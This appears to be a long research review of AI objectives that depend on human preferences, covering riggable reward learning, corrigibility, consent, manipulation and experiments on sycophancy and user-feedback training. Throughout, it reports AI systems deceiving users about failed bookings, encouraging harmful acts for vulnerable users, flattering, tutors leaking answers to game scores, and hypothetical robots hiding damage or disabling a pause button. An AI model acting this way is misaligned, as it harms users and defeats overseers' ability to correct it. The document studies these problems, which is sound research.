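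The other limits therefore have to prevent manipulation. Bounded influence helps, but its formula compares average preferences. Suppose a recommender tosses a coin to decide whether to move a user's politics three points left or right. The average stays the same, so the formula measures no influence, although the user is certain to change. Comparing the full probability distributions over preferences, as Carroll and colleagues do in their constrained objective, would detect this.

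A limit based on epistemic integrity is more promising because it distinguishes Bob from Diana. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not affect Diana's. The limit uses information that the DR-MDP in those examples leaves out, and its evidential standard does not depend on what either person comes to want. But somebody has to decide what the evidence supports, and the limit does not cover influence that changes no factual beliefs.

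Kanwal and Tran do not claim to have avoided moral choices. They report no experiments and leave open how to measure each quantity, how much influence to permit and which baseline to use. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor. They also acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline can protect harmful preferences, such as those caused by addiction.

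### Following the standards of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, while a specialised system would follow criteria for its task. One reason for using these standards instead of preferences is that people's values may be incommensurable, meaning a person has no common scale on which to compare them. Designers who record a complete ranking would then be creating preferences the person doesn't have.

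The standards for an AI's role can settle some questions that preferences leave open. If the standards for therapy chatbots prohibited encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot could not encourage Charlie's even if he endorsed them. The standards for assistants might let Alice cancel her instruction about food only after a day's delay. In both cases, the AI would gain nothing under the standard by changing what its user wants.

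The objective still depends on people in two other ways. Somebody has to judge whether the AI met the standard, and if training rewards the AI for favourable verdicts, it can gain by persuading the judges. People also have to revise the standards periodically, and an AI that expects to be scored by the revised version has a reason to influence the negotiations. Designers could avoid the second problem by having the AI plan with the current standard and ignore future revisions, as the TI-ignoring agent does.

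Choosing whose agreement counts is also a moral choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect different AI systems to follow different standards, and they don't look for one neutral answer that would suit them all. They present their paper as a broad critical review and research agenda, and they don't claim a decisive argument for any one thesis.

### Giving people more power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, leave people's actual goals out of the objective altogether. Their robot tries to increase people's power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The power of one person is

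W = log2 Σ_g V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it. The sum covers every goal on a list, and setting ζ above 1 favours reliable results.

Suppose ζ is 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log2(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The formula for combining people's power also discourages inequality. If one person loses their last choice between two options, no increase in power for someone who already has such a choice can make up for it.

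The researchers tested the idea on a small grid where a locked door separated a person from their destination. The robot did not know the destination. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way.

This objective avoids the original form of the problem. A robot gains nothing by persuading someone to want an easier destination, because the formula counts every destination on the list regardless of which one that person wants. But V(g) depends on people's habits, their expectations of one another and how often they make mistakes, and the robot may be able to change all of these.

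Suppose the robot offers a person k options, each of which achieves a different goal, and β measures how reliably they choose the right one. Too many options lead to errors, so the best number is approximately

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With ζ at 2 and β at 2, the robot offers six options and the person has about 1.1 bits of power. If β rises to 3, the robot offers nineteen options and the person has about 2.4 bits. The robot therefore has an incentive to change how people make decisions. It could do this by teaching them, which many would welcome, but the formula does not distinguish teaching from other methods.

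Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs help them achieve more goals. They suggest penalizing the difference between what people expect of one another and what they actually do. A robot that considers itself very helpful might even disable its own pause button, because a paused robot can't give people power.

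The measure is also not morally neutral. Designers have to decide which goals to list, how much to value reliability and how to compare one person's power with another's. The measure favours keeping options open, which people don't always want. When Alice asks her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, she is asking for fewer options. A power-maximising assistant has a reason to keep fast food available unless it expects poor health to reduce her options more than losing fast food would.

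### A standard that people can dispute

Someone who wants a constant can accept that no constant is neutral, because the constant-versus-variable principle only requires a standard that the AI cannot change. Such a standard may be safer even if people disagree about it, since they can examine a badly chosen date or baseline and argue for a better one. An AI's mistakes are harder to detect when it can change the standard, because the people it has influenced may approve of them. For example, once a recommender has converted Bob, his ratings of 100 make it look successful.

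A constant can still give worse results than a variable. If the designers of Diana's trainer record her preferences while she is tired, the trainer will never nudge her, even if she would later be glad of the nudge. The advantage of a constant is that somebody can notice the mistake and change the record. This works only if some people whom the AI has not influenced can judge the record and have the authority to replace it. The AI must also not plan around the replacement, or it will again have a reason to influence those people.

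How much the choice matters depends on the system. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems with limited and temporary influence may need only a simple model of preferences, while persistent and personalised systems need stronger guarantees. Few people would object to scoring an errand assistant by the user's unprompted request. Any fixed standard would be much more controversial for a companion that talks to someone every day for ten years, but that companion would also have far more opportunity to change a standard that was not fixed.

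## Goals that cannot be stated without later human behaviour

Many goals depend on things people have not done yet, such as giving next week's instructions, correcting a mistake or agreeing to an operation. An AI has to learn such goals while it works, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can change during that time is almost certain to be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle many details in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent" in the career example.

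Suppose a household robot follows the reward function R unless its owner replaces it with R′. The owner does this 30% of the time when the robot works in plain view and 5% of the time when it hides the scratches it makes. The average reward function is therefore 0.7R + 0.3R′ under the first policy and 0.95R + 0.05R′ under the second. The process is riggable because this average depends on the robot's policy. It would be unriggable only if the owner were equally likely to replace R whatever the robot did, in which case the owner would not be supervising the robot.

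The freedom to correct an AI therefore conflicts with the demand for a constant. But riggability means only that an AI can shift its goal, and it has an incentive to do so only if the shift would raise its score. Designers can accept some riggability if they remove that incentive or restrict the AI's means of shifting the goal. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

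### The password

Armstrong gives an example of such a restriction in *Rigging is a form of wireheading*. A bot guards the private part of an online forum and earns reward for admitting people who have a right to enter. It checks this by asking for a password, "Fidelio".

Suppose 100 people visit and 20 of them know the password, but only 5 type it in unprompted. If the bot earns a point for each person who enters the password and gets in, it earns 5 points by waiting. If it can also send one fixed message asking for the password, it earns 20. The process is still uninfluenceable, because the message reveals who knows the password without changing who knows it. If the bot can send any message, it can include the password in its request and earn 100. Armstrong points out that the difference between sending one specific message and sending any message is small, although only the second makes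 the process riggable.

A commenter blamed the standard instead, because knowing a password is a poor substitute for having permission. Designers could replace the password with a list of approved members, which the bot cannot alter by talking to visitors. But the forum's owner would then have to update the list for every new member, whereas the owner can give someone a password at any time. Restricting the bot's messages keeps that flexibility, but the restriction has to be tight. If the designers only banned the word "Fidelio", the bot could still give away the password by asking visitors to name Beethoven's only opera.

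This suggests a partial solution for goals that depend on later human behaviour. Designers fix the standard for success and the channel through which the AI may influence people, but not what people say or do. Kanwal and Tran make a similar separation in their model. The AI's policy determines its actions, while designers and institutions determine the "interaction structure", which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. This separation is clear for a bot with one fixed message, but much less clear for a chatbot, which chooses its own framing in every sentence.

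### Instructions not yet given

Designers can decide in advance who may instruct an assistant, how, and what counts as carrying out an instruction, but not what the instruction will be. That may depend on the assistant's earlier work. Suppose a user asks for a shortlist of flats on Monday and on Tuesday chooses one to view. The assistant could make Tuesday's instruction easier to carry out by leaving out flats whose agents are slow to reply.

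A snapshot from Monday contains the user's criteria but no choice of flat. Asking what the user would have chosen without the assistant doesn't help, because there would have been no shortlist. The reference policy has to include making the shortlist, for example by listing every flat that meets the criteria in order of price. The target is then the flat the user would have picked from that list, and the assistant gains nothing by hiding awkward flats.

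Designers who want to remove the reward for influence can score each day's work separately. The assistant then gets no reward on Monday for making Tuesday easier, but it also has no reason to find out which agents are open on Tuesday unless a supervisor rewards it for doing so. If the target is a latent preference, Monday's criteria and Tuesday's choice are both evidence about the home the user wants. A model of the user's deliberation could select a flat before the user has seen any, which would defeat the purpose of a shortlist. Ordering by price favours cheap flats, which supports the objection that no constant is neutral, but the user can see the rule and ask for a different one.

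### Corrections and shutdown

Here designers can fix who may correct the AI and through which channel, but not whether or when anyone will. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to rebuild a goal so that the AI prefers to accept corrections sent through designated channels. Every action comes in two versions, one that rejects updates and one that accepts them. The new reward for an action is

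Q(s, a0) + δ if the AI accepts updates, and Q(s, a0) if it rejects them

where Q(s, a0) is the value that the original goal gives to the rejecting version in state s, and δ is a small bonus. The AI considers only the reward for its current action, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later.

The household robot expected 10 points from cleaning and would lose 1 point by hiding its owner's button. With δ at 0.1, it scores 10.1 for cleaning and accepting updates, 10 for cleaning and rejecting them, and at most 9.1 for hiding the button. Like the indifference methods, this scoring makes the owner's decision irrelevant to the robot's score. It protects only the designated channel and doesn't specify what the correction should be. The robot also gains nothing by reporting a scratch that might lead its owner to correct it.

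The TI-ignoring agent described earlier also accepts correction. A counterfactual agent, an agent that serves a model of human deliberation, and an AI with fully updated beliefs about a latent preference may all ignore it. Standards for the AI's role could require it to obey a person even when it is sure the person is wrong. This would protect people from an AI with the wrong goal, but it would also let them make some mistakes.

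### Clarifying questions

An AI that asks what people want also chooses how to ask. Suppose 70% of travellers choose a refundable ticket when a booking assistant asks whether they want to risk losing their money, but only 40% do when it asks whether they want to pay extra to be able to cancel. If non-refundable tickets are easier to book, the assistant will ask about paying extra. This is riggable learning because the assistant can shift the average answer.

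Designers can remove this power by fixing the wording. They could also toss a coin between the two questions, in which case 55% of travellers will choose the refundable ticket whatever the assistant does. Neither method produces a neutral answer. According to research that Kanwal and Tran cite, people's stated preferences also depend on the order of questions and on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Designers can only prevent the assistant from choosing how people are influenced.

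A saved answer to a standard question would serve as a snapshot. A counterfactual target would be the answer the traveller would have given to that question, even if the assistant asked something else. Recovering a latent preference from the answers requires a rule for how wording affects them, and no such rule will help if the traveller had no opinion about refunds until somebody asked. Rewarding the assistant equally for both tickets would remove its incentive to choose a particular wording, although a careless question could still sway the traveller. The deliberative approach is unusually practical in this case because the assistant can show travellers both descriptions and let them think, so nobody has to simulate what they would have concluded.

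Fixed wording can rule out useful questions, because these often depend on details that nobody foresaw. Designers could let the AI choose what to ask about but require it to describe each option's price and risks in a set format. This would give the AI less room to influence the answer through its wording, while keeping the conversation flexible.

### Goals about the person

Teachers and therapists are supposed to change people. Carroll and colleagues point out that designers already optimise systems for educational results and emotional well-being. As with the French tutor, removing the reward for changing the person would defeat the purpose. Designers therefore have to specify which part of the person should change and keep the measure of that change out of the AI's control.

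A tutor rewarded for the pupil's satisfaction can gain by setting easy exercises and praising the answers. An exam seems more objective, but that depends largely on whether the tutor knows the questions.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor another language model in mathematics. After each lesson, the pupil attempted the same problem again with the whole conversation in view. The researchers also penalised some versions of the tutor when other models judged that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly.

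| Tutor | Rise in the pupil's solve rate | Lessons in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Rewarded only for the solve rate | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| With a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| With a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor rewarded only for the solve rate behaved like the forum bot, supplying the answer that was meant to show what the pupil knew. The penalty reduced this behaviour but also the measured gain, so designers had to decide how much gain to give up to have the tutor supply fewer answers.

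Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried something closer to a test set in advance. They prepared 8,671 pairs of similar problems. The tutor taught the first problem in a pair, and the pupil then attempted the second, which the tutor had not seen. During the test, the researchers hid everything the tutor had said and left only the pupil's own words. They also measured the pupil's starting ability before the lesson, because the score was

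(solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

whenever the pupil improved. If a pupil goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the score is 0.4. If the tutor could first confuse the pupil so that the starting rate was only 0.2, the same final result would score 0.625. Measuring the starting rate in advance prevents this.

The fixed test did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions, which it did in 61% of lessons. Telling the pupil the answer no longer raised the score, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage the practice. When the researchers added a penalty for false statements and for handing over the solution, the tutor still gave solutions away in 31% of lessons. The pupil's average gain was nearly the same, at 0.23 without the penalty and 0.25 with it. The repair needed both a fixed standard and a rule about how the tutor could influence the pupil, and it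 only partly worked. The comparison used one small tutor model, one training run for each version and a simulated pupil, so human pupils might respond differently.

An objective based on a test fixed in advance also omits whatever the test does not measure. After training, the tutor asked for justifications more than twice as often but stopped assigning independent work. The benefits of independent work appear over many problems, and each training lesson covered only one. Such a tutor could teach every lesson well and still leave its pupils dependent on it.

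Therapy is harder to test because a patient's own reports are often the best measure of progress. Designers can choose the questionnaire, have somebody else administer it and wait several months. But good therapy may change how patients judge their lives as well as how they feel. Scoring the result by the patient's original judgement can therefore preserve the outlook that therapy was meant to change. If the final judgement is used instead, the therapist is rewarded for producing a satisfied patient. Requiring the treatment to be unambiguously desirable avoids this choice, but would prevent the therapist from helping patients who initially think they deserve to suffer. Estimating what a patient would have thought without therapy has mainly the same problem as using their original judgement. A latent preference or a model of deliberation could favour recovery if designers could distinguish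 the patient's values from the illness. Professional standards make that distinction explicit, so people can dispute it.

### Consent

In the gridworld experiment, the counterfactual agent took the money without asking the mother, because it already knew her answer. Skipping the question is efficient for career advice, but a surgeon is not allowed to operate just because a model predicts that the patient would agree. The patient's agreement is evidence that she wants the operation, and it is also part of what makes the operation permissible.

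An AI that treats consent only as evidence will sometimes act without asking for it. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a patient would let it send her records to a specialist. Sending them is worth 10 points if she would agree and −10 if she would not. The expected value is 9.8 if the assistant sends them at once and 9.9 if it asks first. If the time spent asking is worth more than 0.1 points, the assistant sends them without asking. The patient could reasonably object even if the prediction was right, because the decision was hers.

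Designers can fix which actions need consent, what people must hear beforehand and how they can change their minds, but the answer has to depend on what each person later says. A snapshot of a patient's "yes" is no longer valid consent once she has withdrawn it. The counterfactual, deliberative and latent-preference approaches can all estimate whether she would agree, which may help a doctor decide what to offer, but the doctor still needs her actual consent.

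Requiring an actual "yes" from the patient creates the same problem as the password. If an AI earns 10 points for performing a procedure and 0 if the patient refuses, it gains by persuading her. Designers can have someone else ask for consent, using an approved explanation, and give the AI the same 10 points if she refuses. The AI then gains nothing by influencing her answer, but it also has no reason to suggest a procedure that patients would want.

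Someone also has to decide which answers count. Kanwal and Tran cite bioethical accounts of informed consent that distinguish a person's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. If the AI made this judgement, it could classify every refusal as a symptom of illness. Standards from medicine and law are better suited than any single record of preferences, but they were written for human professionals, who can ask a colleague when a case is unclear.

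### What makes influence legitimate

The partial repair assumes that designers can identify acceptable channels of influence. A ban on all influence would be simple, but it would exclude honest advice. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly separates permissible preference change from manipulation, and gives weight to people's preferences about how their own preferences change. Someone might welcome a friend's arguments for vegetarianism but object to an advertiser producing the same change.

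Most accounts look at how the influence works rather than at its outcome. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasizes secrecy more, describing manipulation as covertly pursuing an aim the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. It also treats influence as more serious when the user is vulnerable, the resulting action is hard to reverse, or the influencer has much more power. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds coercion, which works by restricting a person's acceptable alternatives.

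These accounts differ on what an AI would have to avoid. If an assistant discloses that it is trying to sell insurance and then frightens an anxious customer into buying it, it has not hidden its aim, but it may still have bypassed the customer's reasoning. Intention is another difficulty. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses whether terms like manipulation can apply to a system's output when no human user intended the influence. If manipulation has to be deliberate, a recommender that radicalises people as a side effect is not manipulating them, and a rule against manipulation would permit it.

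Some parts of the line are fairly easy to write into an objective. Designers can require an AI to disclose its aim, and they can penalise false statements, as Macina and colleagues did. They can also let people stop or reverse a process that is changing them. But the ability to stop is not enough, because a person may approve each of ten small changes and end up with views they would have rejected at the start.

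It is much harder to measure whether an argument works through reason. Researchers could have an AI argue for true claims with some listeners and false claims with others. If 60% accepted the true claims and 58% accepted the false ones, the evidence would have contributed little to the AI's success. This would be a useful test but a poor objective, because an AI rewarded for the difference could widen it by arguing badly for the false claims.

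*SHAPE* (2023) treats influence as acceptable unless it has a property that makes it wrongful, and sets out to list such properties. Such a list allows most ordinary conversation, but, like the ban on the word "Fidelio", it also allows any method that nobody thought to include. A list of permitted methods is safer but much more restrictive, so it suits a booking assistant better than a companion or a therapist.

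The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continuing disagreement over how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concludes that current frameworks cannot reliably make this distinction for AI agents. To enforce it in difficult cases, designers therefore have to rely on human judges, whom the AI may have a reason to influence, or on models trained to imitate those judges.

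## Evidence on whether trained systems influence people when the objective rewards it

An objective can reward an AI for influencing people without the AI ever learning to do so, and an AI can influence people under an objective that gives it no reason to. Only experiments can show how often either happens, and their results can bear on four separate claims:

- The system is able to influence people, so those who use it end up with different beliefs, wishes or habits.
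- The objective rewards influence, so the system scores higher if it changes people than if it leaves them alone.
- The system has learned to influence people, so it does this more after training than before, or more than a similar system without the reward.
- The system intends the influence, so it represents the effect on the person and acts to bring that effect about.

If users give a chatbot more thumbs-up ratings after training, its answers may have improved, it may have learned to flatter, or its users may have come to expect less. Evidence for one of these explanations may not help much in judging the other two.

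Chatbots can influence real people. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and affirm their beliefs, encouraged dependence, misled novices and made people's attitudes more extreme. It is harder to establish whether a reward for influence causes this behavior.

### The same objective under different training methods

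Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that two systems with the same objective can differ in whether they learn to exploit it. In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction is zero for both if it ignores its effect on later numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. If that variation normally adds 1 to the squared error, the program can increase its error by about 0.25 now to reduce it by 1 at the next step.

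In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always reduces the current reward by 0.5 and increases the reward at the next step by 1. Cooperation stands for any behaviour that makes later work easier, such as changing a user's tastes. In both tests, the researchers trained the learners to maximise only the current step's reward, so a learner passes if it ignores the later gain.

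Learners trained by ordinary methods almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners in a population with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often gave up present reward for later gains, although performance was measured the same way. A learner that had cooperated on the previous step started the scored step in a better position, so it was more likely to be copied.

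Agents could also fail without this selection. Under Q-learning, they kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that rarely changes its behaviour mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. It can therefore learn to value cooperation about as highly as defection, even though defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step.

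The researchers also simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. As in the earlier simulation of twenty recommenders, what users saw changed both their interests and how often they visited. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. When the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training produced extra change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate recommenders could not exploit the incentive.

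Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that another learner benefited from any change it made. This reduced the behaviour to nearly normal levels in most versions of the two small tests, but did not work well in the recommender.

These users were a few lines of code that the researchers programmed to change, so the results are not evidence of how easily real readers change. They do show that designers cannot predict a system's behaviour from its objective alone, because the training method also determines which rewards the system can find.

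### Penalising changes in simulated users' tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether a different objective would reduce this influence. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users' tastes began near 130° and gradually shifted to suit what the users expected the recommender to show them. Users' choices were more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving their tastes toward those parts.

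The penalised objective gave equal weight to three scores for the items users chose. One score used their preferences at the time, another used their initial preferences, and the third used the preferences they would have developed if recommendations had been random. The recommender could change only the first set of preferences, so the objective combined one variable with two constants.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
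|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement by moving users' tastes to one part of the circle. What users then chose had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% but kept users much closer to both fixed standards. The unpenalised one-step recommender, which ignored later engagement, also concentrated users' tastes somewhat, so some influence occurred even without a reward for it.

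The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The rise therefore shows only that training can reduce influence when the objective penalises it, not that users would be better off.

A real company could not observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. They used this model to train new recommenders and to predict the results. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was 15.15, close to the true value of 15.52, but its estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, against a true value of 3.36. The model still ranked them correctly, but its estimate was least accurate for the recommender that changed users most. Carroll and colleagues chose conditions under which a recommender would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that real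 settings may differ.

### Chatbots rated by simulated users

Chatbots can influence people in many more ways than recommenders can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, the simulated users approved or disapproved, and training made approved behaviour more likely. The researchers used 128,000 different opening situations of four kinds.

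| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Supporting the wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| A user asks about politics | Sharing the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| A booking fails, and the user cannot see this | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success or discourage the booking |
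| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |

The problem grew in all four situations, often within a few rounds. But only two clearly reward the chatbot for changing the user: the booking conversations, where it gains by giving the user a false belief, and the advice conversations, where it gains by altering the user's decision. In the therapy-style and political conversations, users already hold the wish or opinion that the chatbot endorses, so it can earn approval just by recognising what they want to hear.

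Williams and colleagues then assumed that only a minority of therapy-style users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and give harmful encouragement only to them. Targeting them increases total approval. If 98 of 100 users approve only of honest advice and the other two only of encouragement, honest advice for everyone gets 98 approvals, encouragement for everyone gets two, and giving each group what it approves of gets all 100. An average over all users would barely reveal the harm.

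The safeguards had mixed results. The researchers added standard safety examples to the training data, but this had little effect on harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the chatbot's results on public safety tests, but those tests had mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. The researchers also used another language model to remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

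These experiments still rewarded influence. The filter removed only the examples of influence it could detect, so the chatbot learned subtler methods from those that remained. MONA changed the reward itself by not crediting a step for later gains, but its experiments did not involve influencing people.

The researchers simulated the users and instructed them how to respond, which limits what these results can show. They call the advice conversations unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but training over longer conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. They cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. That study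 supports the general mechanism but not the targeting of vulnerable users.

### Learned behaviour without clear intent

Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning privately before replying. In that reasoning, it nearly always described harmful encouragement as good for the user, and it often proposed to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own good. In rare cases, it stated a harmful aim without justifying it as good for the user.

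A model's written reasoning is some evidence of its intent, but it may not be what produces the reply. The chatbot had not written private reasoning during training, and it sometimes misread the user's situation in a way that justified the behaviour training had rewarded. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and draw no firm conclusion about what the chatbot intended.

A system can also learn to exploit a changed environment without anything resembling intent. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the agent's whole policy was a single number that set its chance of defecting. The agent had no representation of its future self and no plan to benefit it. Selection preserved the numbers that had led to higher scores. Designers who wait for evidence of intent may therefore miss influence that an objective has already trained into a system.

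### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered real users so noticeably that the company withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

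The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before release with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to trust the positive user results. User approval therefore helped both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, so it was not an independent check on a system rewarded for pleasing users.

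This is evidence of learned behaviour in a widely used system, although it comes from OpenAI's own early assessment. The company changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also did not measure whether users' beliefs or preferences changed. A model can learn from old ratings that people like praise, and then praise new users, without having changed the people who gave those ratings.

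### Flattery learned from a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model stays constant while an AI learns from it, but it can still reward flattery because the raters it was trained on had a weakness for it. The AI then gets more reward by flattering, even though this changes no human-dependent quantity in the objective.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually rewards high-scoring replies while penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In an idealised version, the trained model's probabilities follow the rule

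new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly training pursues the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy rises exactly when agreement with a user's false belief goes together, among the original model's replies, with a higher value of e^(β × reward).

Suppose a model originally agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. The frozen reward model gives 1 to every agreeing reply and 0.5 to every correction. With no change in the users or the raters, the trained model agrees 54% of the time when β is 2 and 76% when β is 4. Generating four replies from the original model and keeping the one with the highest reward also produces agreement 76% of the time, because the chance that at least one of the four agrees is 1 − 0.7⁴.

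The original model's behaviour also matters. If it agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, training with β at 2 would raise this to less than 3%. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents an increase. In the first example, a penalty of 0.5 would give both kinds of reply the same reward. The model would still agree 30% of the time, as it did before training. In their computational experiments, agreeing and correcting replies often received different rewards, and these differences changed behaviour in every set-up they examined.

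Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested a fixed model of approval on real users of Meta's chatbot. Users could react to a message with a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, trained either without the hearts reward or with it at a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. Each version received at least a million prompts.

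Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with the smaller weight and 28% more to the one with the larger weight. At the usual rate, a 28% increase is about one extra heart per 3,600 messages. The chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly", while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for the hearts reward, the chatbot repeatedly ended its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot had learned to imitate those endings.

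Han and colleagues assigned users at random, so their results are good evidence that the reward changed the chatbot and that the chatbot changed how often real people responded with hearts. The results don't show that people's wishes changed or that their experience was worse. Users may have given some of the extra hearts because the replies were better.

The strength of raters' preference for agreeable replies varies between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether that agreement was justified. The grader matched expert decisions on about 92% of test cases. In one collection, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6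 percentage points. The differences in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Ties were the most common result in all three.

Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was right. Raters' preferences were much less consistent when the user made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships. Raters in one collection favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Designers can therefore reduce the problem by choosing which raters they ask and how they ask them, but this doesn't make the resulting standard any more or less constant.

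A fixed standard can also favour flattery even when no human ratings are recorded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead a language model acting as judge to prefer agreement. They then trained a small model under written instructions that emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement after 1,000 training steps. The researchers had selected values likely to increase such agreement, and values chosen at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

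### Training on live reactions

Training on current users' reactions avoids some errors of a frozen model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live video recommender that had relied on a reward model it could exploit. In tests on real users, training with the reward model raised watch time by 0.537%, while training on users' reactions raised it by 0.610%. The report presents live reactions as a way to reduce this exploitation because they reflect real preferences. But using them also makes the human term a variable again, and longer watch time does not show whether users became easier to keep watching.

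Cursor, which makes software for programmers, can now complete this cycle in about five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company releases a version of its coding model, turns users' responses into rewards, trains the model on them and releases the next version. In a test on real users, the model's edits survived in their code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

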